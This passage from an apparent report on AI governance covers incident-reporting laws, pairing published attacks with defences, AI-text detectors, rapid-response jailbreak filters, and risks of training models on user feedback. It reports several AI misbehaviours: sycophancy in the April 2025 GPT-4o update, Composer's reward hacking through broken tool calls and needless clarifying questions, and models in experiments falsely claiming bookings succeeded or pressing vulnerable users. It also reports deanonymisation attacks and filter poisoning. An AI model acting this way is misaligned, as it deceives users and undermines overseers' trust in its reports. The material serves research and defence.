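SB 53 and the RAISE Act also cover some incidents that can happen without a malicious user, such as a developer losing control of a model and causing deaths as a result. Neither law requires a company to report an ordinary fraud ring or a user who fantasises about a shooting. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people but would fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, because it had fewer than 50 casualties and the harm did not come about in any of the ways the law lists.

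The European code covers more cases. It applies to companies that sign it and make the most capable general-purpose models. If such a company had reason to think its model contributed to a similar attack in Europe, it would have to report the deaths to the authorities within ten days, but it would not have to report the conversations that led it to ban the attacker eight months earlier.

The chikungunya platform would probably also fall outside all three rules, because Anthropic found worrying research but no resulting injury. The much older US requirement to report apparent child sexual abuse material is the clearest duty to report users' misuse without proof of further harm.

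Canada may go further. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies more accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). A duty to report threats would give company executives less discretion, but legislators would still have to decide how credible and specific a threat must be before companies had to report it. If they punished only failures to report, companies would have a strong incentive to send the police every doubtful case.

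## Publishing a defence together with an attack

Providers find some weaknesses by investigating their own users, but outside researchers find others and usually want to publish them. The NeurIPS checklist suggests that researchers who publish an attack also publish a defence, such as a detector for the harmful output, a patch, or test data that other people can use to check their own systems.

The argument for publishing a defence together with an attack is that attackers may discover the weakness anyway, and a warning alone leaves defenders to start from nothing. Anyone building a detector needs examples of what it should detect, and the researcher who built the attack already has plenty. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that researchers who publish risky work point readers to mitigations where appropriate. For a paper on video manipulation, these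 could include algorithms that detect altered images.

The same guidance warns that researchers can satisfy such policies on paper while ignoring their purpose, and that a list of mitigations can create a false sense of security. An author can fairly easily add a detector that works on their own samples, then use it as an excuse for publishing something dangerous. Text generators are a good test of this worry because their developers have been releasing detectors since 2019.

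### Grover as its own detector

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a headline. Readers trusted propaganda more after Grover rewrote it, with the average rating rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The researchers still argued for releasing Grover because a version of it was the best detector of its own articles, with an accuracy of 92%, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors and 50% for guessing.

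Much of that gap came from the detector's size. These are the detailed results against the largest Grover, in which the best rival scored only 70%:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, middle | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover, smallest | 124 million | 71.3% |

Grover beat the other detectors of similar size by about 9 percentage points. The other 12 points came from using a detector four times as large. Zellers and colleagues wrote that Grover detects fake news effectively "even when the generator is much larger", which somewhat overstates an accuracy of 71.3%.

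The researchers had better evidence that defenders need samples of a generator's output. A detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover did no better than guessing. Adding thousands of articles from the middle-sized Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. This is a good reason to give defenders a smaller version of a generator, but a weaker reason to give everybody the largest. The researchers also argued that withholding the largest Grover would not have stopped a well-funded propagandist, since they estimated that its data and training cost about $35,000.

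### What 95% accuracy is worth

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. In May, while it was still withholding the two largest, it published sample outputs from all four so that others could build detectors. It released the largest model with a detector that was about 95% accurate. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) accepted that releasing generators can help defenders, but replied to Zellers and colleagues that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable."

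OpenAI said that its detector's 95% accuracy was too low for it to work alone, and that publishing the detector would help some people evade it. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A hypothetical website where 1% of posts are machine-written shows why. If the detector is equally accurate on human-written and machine-written posts, about 16% of its flags are correct at 95% accuracy, 91% at 99.9% and 99% at 99.99%.

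The 95% also came from long passages written by GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that Grover missed most of its output. But Grover almost never flagged human text, so the partners argued that even 1% or 2% of flagged posts could justify suspicion of a whole network. For example, a detector that catches 2% of machine-written articles would flag about ten of a network's 500. If the articles were written by humans and the false-positive rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of even one flag would be only about 5%. A detector that is nearly useless for judging one article can therefore still help an investigator who has already linked the accounts.

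In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a detector meant to work on text from many companies' models. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it caught 26% of AI-written text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. At those rates, if a tenth of a school's essays were AI-written, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

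### Detecting AI text in 2026

Detectors have become very good at identifying AI text that nobody has edited, although OpenAI expected in 2019 that detection would become harder as models grew. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model prompted to judge the text, each caught 97% of fully AI-written documents. Of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

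One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other work supports the low false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Even with no flags in 9,687 documents, however, the true rate could be about 3 in 10,000, so a university checking 100,000 honest essays might still accuse 30 students. Pangram 4 was also weaker outside English, where it caught about 71% of machine-written text.

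Edited text is much harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what a detector should flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on abstracts of research papers. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013–15. When a model polished existing abstracts, the detectors flagged 38–80% of them, depending on the detector and the period. After a commercial evasion tool rewrote the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts, the detectors flagged 4% or fewer.

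Someone who used AI to improve their own writing was therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who generated an abstract and disguised it. However, the polishing prompt went further than correcting grammar by asking for more human-sounding prose, and the researchers didn't check whether the evasion tool preserved the meaning. An operator can reduce false positives by ignoring borderline results, but will then miss more AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. For one of them, the rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted as flags.

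Desai and colleagues also published what amounts to an attack on anonymity. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, and the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The researchers said they had no strong defence to offer. Models rarely refuse such requests, deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models, and rewriting a text with AI helps only partly. Admitting this is more useful to an anonymous reviewer than overselling a weak defence, because the reviewer can at least judge the risk.

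### Retraining a filter from a few examples

A detector released once gets out of date. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that providers instead prepare to update their defences as soon as they see a new attack. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider finds a jailbreak that worked, perhaps by checking replies after users have received them.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, aimed at different harmful requests.
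3. The provider retrains the filter that screens incoming prompts, using the variants and ordinary harmless prompts.
4. It adjusts the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as often as before.

The researchers tried this with six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. After the filter had seen one example of each kind, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had not seen. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 1.3% with up to 1,000 generated variants of each kind, compared with 12% without any.

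Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, perhaps partly because the retraining used harmless prompts from the same public collection as the test. Real users might see a larger increase.

A 93.6% reduction still leaves openings for a persistent attacker. If an altered attack originally worked half the time, it would now work 3.2% of the time, and 22 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The researchers had also prepared the altered versions in advance, so nobody was looking for gaps in the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single reply can cause great harm. Rapid response should work better against a fraud ring, which needs a model's help for weeks.

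Later versions automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that adapted to new jailbreaks after a median of two training updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. It kept an F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts (F1 combines precision and recall).

The security company Sangfor has used such a system in its product since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the system adapts to a new threat in 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40–90 hours for the old process. In two months, its responses to 14 of 15 new threats met the company's own standard for release without people taking over. The system needs at least 30 examples of each threat, whereas the earlier experiment used one.

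Half of Sangfor's generated training data is harmless. For a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples cover the same subject so that the filter doesn't learn to block every mention of gambling. The system can learn to block whatever its operator calls harmful, and one of the six categories and techniques in the study was misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Learning from attacks also creates a new weakness. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers can corrupt a rapid-response filter through the examples it learns from.

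### What makes a paired defence credible

A defence needs testing by people who know how it works and adapt their attacks to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that 12 well-known defences failed fully or substantially under such testing. A paper that tests its defence only on the attack it introduces doesn't show whether the defence would stop attackers who have read the paper. Authors can test this by paying outsiders to try to break the defence before release, as Anthropic did with Constitutional Classifiers++, and can report how long the outsiders tried.

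A paper that publishes a defence together with an attack should also report the defence's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, alongside the share of attacks it catches. For text detectors, this rate should cover the people whom false alarms would hurt, such as students who write in a second language or use AI to correct their grammar. Karr and colleagues tested neither group separately, so even their critical study doesn't show how often detectors wrongly flag these students' work.

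Affected providers need private notice of an attack, and time to respond, before researchers publish it. In computer security, this practice is called coordinated disclosure. The CLIOPATRA researchers, for example, reported their attack to Anthropic. Peng and colleagues recommend encouraging such disclosure and paying bounties for new jailbreaks, because a provider can't retrain a filter on an attack it hasn't seen. Sangfor's experience suggests that researchers should send a few dozen working examples as well as a description, and that a delay of days might be enough for some filters.

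Coordinated disclosure is harder when an attack works on many companies' models, because every extra recipient could leak it. Solaiman and colleagues said in 2019 that OpenAI would have to alert those affected if it found GPT-2 being misused, but they left open how AI researchers should decide whom to notify and when.

Finally, a defence needs maintenance after it is published. The GPT-2 detector was built for one family of models, and people soon needed to detect text from others. A university group may have no money for maintenance, so it could release its test data and let providers build their own filters. Ming and colleagues note that few papers on new jailbreaks include a test set, and they released nine.

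### Whether publication rules changed what researchers did

The broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 are the best available evidence on what researchers do when a conference makes them discuss harm. Ashurst and colleagues found that about 25% of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. On average, the statements used words like "positive" 4.6 times and words like "negative" 3.6 times. They used words like "strength" about twice as often as words like "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure, but these fit the researchers' concern that authors had reasons to play down harms. Some authors did examine the risks of their work thoroughly.

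None of this shows whether the requirement changed the research itself. The study covers only statements in accepted papers from a single year, so it can't identify anyone who dropped a project, delayed a release or built a detector because of the rule. Partnership on AI warns that authors may hide the most serious risks if they think admitting them could get a paper rejected. In that case, a stricter rule could produce less honest statements.

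A better study would compare papers that introduced attacks before and after a rule took effect. It would count how many papers included a working defence or test data, and how many authors had warned the affected providers. It would also need to follow the defences for a year or two, since OpenAI's 2023 detector would have counted as a success in its first month.

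## Tracking what a model learns from its users' ratings and behaviour

A provider that trains a model on users' reactions without checking what the model learns can harm ordinary users, even if it catches every fraudster. These reactions may be explicit, such as a thumbs-up, or implicit, such as keeping an edit, complaining or leaving. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team, for example, recorded whether a user continued a conversation within ten minutes of a reply.

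### From a reaction to a changed model

At Meta, Han and colleagues collected a million replies and labelled each by whether the user had reacted with a heart. Users do this for only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the data used to train a model that predicts hearts. To train the chatbot, they had it write four replies to each prompt, scored them with the predictor and adjusted the chatbot's weights to make the best-scoring reply more likely. Most of those replies never reached a user, so any mistake in the predictor directly affected the training.

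Companies usually combine such a score with others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward, which measures quality, and 0.5 on predicted ratings. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $m$ is the main reward, $u$ the rating score and $w$ the weight on ratings, the total is

$$R = m + w\,u$$

| Weight on ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
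|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | Candour |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | Candour |
| 0.5 | 1.050 | 1.050 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | Flattery |

The flattering reply loses 0.2 on the main reward and gains 0.4 on ratings, so it wins once the weight exceeds 0.5.

Two changes that are each safe alone can also produce flattery when combined. Suppose the company gives ratings a weight of 0.4 and adds a score for continued conversation with a weight of 0.3. The candid reply gets 0.5 on this new score and the flattering one gets 0.7. The candid reply still has the higher total if the company makes only one of these changes, but with both, the flattering reply scores 1.17 and the candid one 1.15.

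The tipping point differs from prompt to prompt, so a real model changes gradually as the weight rises. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, while the extra goodbyes appeared in about 21,000 replies per million.

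### How strongly users prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please a user when it should correct them. Evidence is mixed for the common explanation that people reward it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing models, people chose the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. The gap was similar in a second dataset but only 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

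Some of the preference for agreeable replies is reasonable, because many users are right. For false or unjustified moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether training on a company's ratings makes a model sycophantic may therefore depend on whom the company asks and how.

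Ratings from a live product give more cause for concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where distortion appeared to have happened, the share was still above average for beliefs but well below average for value judgements or actions. One possible reason is that people regret a bad decision more readily than they notice a false belief. If so, ratings will be least useful for detecting harms that users don't notice.

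Training can also exaggerate a weak preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how stronger optimisation selects replies with more extreme rewards. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply wins about 54% of the time if ties are counted as coin flips. As a rough illustration, suppose half of a model's replies are flattering, flattering replies win at that rate, and each round of training makes the model copy the winners of random pairs. If nothing counteracted this, about 90% of its replies would be flattering after 25 rounds.

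The CharacterFlywheel team found a warning sign of excessive optimisation. It scored each new version with two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on internal conversations. Version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time under the first model but only 43.7% under the second. In a live test, one measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now suspects excessive optimisation when a win rate exceeds 65% or the gap between the two scores is wide.

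### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights or a comparison with a version trained without the ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

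Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training had also used as a reward, so a model that flattered users could be expected to pass.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

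The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems of behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned to:

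- give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its published principles
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, added that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This is sensible but hard to do. Han and colleagues found that whether users return is much harder to predict from individual replies than whether they press a heart. Users may also keep returning to a model that flatters them.

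OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later work that supports the concern, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. A sycophancy test that starts every conversation without information about the user could therefore miss part of the problem.

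### A new version every five hours

OpenAI had days to examine its update before release. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor described a much faster process for updating Composer, its model that edits software at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

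When a model is trained on user feedback in short cycles, nearly all the feedback comes from the version being trained. This helps because feedback on an old version is a poor guide to a new one that behaves differently, and repeated training on it can make the model overdo a habit.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures resemble the behaviour that the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

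The process also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, so a broken call that goes unscored is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They don't explain how they noticed the problem.

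In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too many. Cursor found through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

Meta's CharacterFlywheel paper reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to ask too few clarifying questions. Anyone monitoring such a system should watch for both increases and decreases in how often the model asks for clarification.

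Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users than in simulations, but also harder to hide, because users notice when the work isn't done. This is fairly convincing for programming, where bad code often fails quickly, but less convincing for advice. If a model praises a poor business plan, the user may give the response a thumbs-up and not lose money on the plan until a year later.

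Cursor also watches for odd habits during its main training runs, before release. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions that left long chains of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool but the command line. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. But one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for a whole session, so for Composer 2.5 Cursor began targeting some of its training at the step where the mistake occurred.

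### Behaviour that affects only a few users

The failures at OpenAI and Cursor were broad enough to show up in overall figures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce harm that would not show up in such figures. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

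In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as wanting to return to drugs. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those desires. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

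Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change in most of the trained models. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead talked users out of making the booking.

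These experiments show that targeting is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in products. The users were simulated, and the models are now old. The descriptions of the vulnerable users also made them easy to recognise, although the result held even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Later work found targeting in newer models. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden instructions to promote an option that they would not normally recommend. Twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to push it. One airline assistant, for example, cited a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The instructions caused this behaviour, not training on ratings, so the study doesn't confirm the earlier result, but it does show that current models can tailor pressure to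 a vulnerable person.

Its method is also useful for testing new versions. Jiang and colleagues wrote pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and its opposite. A provider could send such pairs to an old and a new model and calculate

$$\tau = (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}) - (c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}})$$

where $v$ is the rate of harmful replies to the vulnerable messages and $c$ the rate for the matching control messages. If $v$ rises from 4% to 12% and $c$ from 3% to 4%, then $\tau$ is 7 percentage points. The new version has become worse mainly for vulnerable people. The provider can learn this without profiling any real user.

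OpenAI found a harmless habit concentrated in a small group of real users. After it released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. The habit came from a reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality, rather than from users' ratings. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to replies mentioning goblins or gremlins.

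The habit also spread to replies written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate during training. Some of the model's outputs also became training data, and GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too.

### A procedure for monitoring feedback

These cases suggest six precautions, each of which would have caught or limited at least one of the failures:

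| Precaution | Failure | What the operator would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Log each part of the reward, including discarded examples | Cursor's broken tool calls | More discarded examples on difficult tasks |
| Keep fixed behaviour tests outside training | GPT-4o's sycophancy | More agreement with false claims |
| Compare each version with earlier ones | Meta's farewells and Cursor's needless questions | More replies with "bye"; fewer edits |
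| Break results down by user group | Targeted manipulation and the goblins | A sharp rise in one small group |
| Release in stages | CharacterFlywheel's version 12 | Lower use in a limited live test |
| Set rollback triggers in advance | The decision to launch GPT-4o | Testers' doubts that required a delay |

A single total reward can rise while an important part of it falls, so developers need to log each part separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours at different times after a reply, instead of one reaction. If a model begins to exploit one of these behaviours, the developer can identify which one and reverse its effect on the reward.

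Behaviour tests need to distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy, or the company may train its model to argue with people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built 3,298 test messages labelled by whether the user's claim deserves support. Such messages stop being an independent check once a company trains on them. The company should keep some test messages unchanged for long-term comparison and add new ones as people's use of the model changes.

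OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes comparing model versions by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write another. OpenAI used this method to predict how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur after release. Across several releases, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. The method would also have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 had started using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. It can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

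Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow change. If an unwanted behaviour became 1% more common with every release, and a company released a new version every five hours, the behaviour would become roughly four times as common in 30 days, although no single step would look alarming. The operator should also compare new versions with one from a month or more ago.

Breaking results down by group can reveal large changes that averages hide. Suppose a company checks 10,000 replies, of which 200 go to vulnerable users, and 1% of replies are harmful both for those users and for everyone else. If the rate for vulnerable users rises to 10%, the total rises from 100 harmful replies to 118, which could easily be chance, but the number sent to vulnerable users rises from 2 to 20, which is too large an increase to be chance. Han and colleagues split their live test by type of conversation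 and found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which would be good places to look for emotional dependence.

Staged release limits how many people encounter a problem that the tests missed. The CharacterFlywheel team typically gave a new version to 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who kept the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller first stage, in which only staff used a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use. A small first stage would not have been enough for GPT-4o, which passed its A/B test because OpenAI was measuring the wrong things. A company that releases every five hours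 can't wait a week for each version, but it could keep a random group of users on an older version for comparison.

The company should write down what would make it roll back a model before it sees the results, when nobody has a launch to defend. It might decide to withdraw a version if its rate of agreement with false claims rises by two percentage points, or to delay one if two testers independently report the same problem. It also needs someone with the authority to restore the old model at any hour. A sudden jump in ratings should prompt an investigation, partly because people may be submitting false feedback to manipulate the model.

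Restoring an old version can also upset users. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality. A rollback changes it again, so a company should try to find problems while only a small share of its users have the new version.

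## Detecting self-reinforcing feedback and poisoned feedback

When a company retrains a model on its users' behaviour, the new data partly reflects the previous version of the model, because that version influenced what users did. This is called a feedback loop. The failures of GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer involved rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, but a feedback loop can distort a model even when every record is accurate and nobody is trying to cheat.

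### Patrols that create their own evidence

The best-known example of self-reinforcing feedback is predictive policing. Software such as PredPol uses past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Officers then record crimes where they patrol, which sends more patrols to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of this. Each day one officer goes to one of two districts, and each district's chance of getting the patrol equals its share of past records. If the officer finds a crime, that district gains a record.

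Suppose that North and South have the same amount of crime, and that every patrol finds one crime. North happens to start with three records and South with two. One possible run goes like this:

| Day | Patrol goes to | North's records | South's records | North's chance of the next patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 1 | North | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | North | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | South | 5 | 3 | 63% |
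| 4 | North | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | North | 7 | 3 | 70% |

Averaged over many runs, North's share stays at 60% because nothing in the records moves it toward the correct 50%, but a single run can end almost anywhere. North's final share follows a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts, here Beta(3, 2). North ends up with more than 80% of patrols in about 18% of runs, and with between 45% and 55% in only about 15%. If the counts had started at 300 and 200, nearly every run would end close to 60%, so a longer history of skewed records makes the skew harder to undo.

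When crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol, even with rates as close as 10% and 11%, an example from Ensign and colleagues. With a difference that small, however, this takes a very long time. If the two districts started level and chance played no part, the quieter district's records would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold before the other received 90% of patrols. Larger differences act much faster, especially if the system discards old records. In a simulation based on drug crime in two Oakland districts, with 1% of records disappearing each day, the district with 56.7% of the crime ended up with all the patrols within 1,000 days.

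Residents' reports weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports had half the weight in the Oakland example, the model's formula would give the busier district about 60% of patrols, only slightly too many. But this assumes that people in both districts report crime at the true rate, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

The researchers correct for this by discarding records from each district in proportion to how often officers go there. If 90 of 100 patrols go to North and each patrol finds one crime, the department drops 90% of North's records and 10% of South's, which leaves nine from each. This throws away 82 accurate records. The department could instead keep every record and count each one from South nine times as heavily. Neither version can help a district that gets no patrols. In simulations, the correction brought the simple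 model to the true rates. It also worked when applied to PredPol's input data, without changing the software, although the results remained noisy.

A misuse monitor can develop the same loop if the provider retrains its classifier only on the flags that reviewers confirm.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. A bank, for example, may charge high interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank keeps retraining on the results, each new model is

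$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of numbers set by training after $t$ rounds, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. $Z$ is one example from that data, $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss (the penalty for the model's error on that example), and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The next model is the one with the lowest average loss on data that the current model helped create.

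Whether this process settles depends on how strongly the data reacts to the model:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$$

The right-hand side contains the distance between two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. $W_1$, the earth mover's distance, measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one model's data into the other's. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is small if similar models produce similar data. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

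$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data changes. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance.

A stable model is one that retraining would leave unchanged, which does not make it harmless. Suppose the bank has two equal groups of borrowers and predicts that 50% plus $\theta$ of the riskier group will default, and 50% minus $\theta$ of the other. With no influence from the bank, the true rates would be 60% and 40%. Its interest rates move them further apart by $0.3\,\theta$ in each direction. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example from Perdomo and colleagues.)

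| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted default, riskier group | Actual default, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Lowest error | 0.250 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but only because the bank has pushed an extra 4.3% of the riskier group into default. The model with the lowest average error is worse for those borrowers, and its predictions are wrong. Its error is still lower because more extreme default rates are easier to predict.

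Under suitable conditions, the stable model is close to the one with the lowest error. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in other cases the only stable model has the highest error. There may also be no stable model. If a traffic app sends everyone down whichever of two roads was clear yesterday, that road will be jammed today, and each retraining will switch the app's recommendation to the other road. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such abrupt changes are common when people act on a prediction only if it crosses a threshold.

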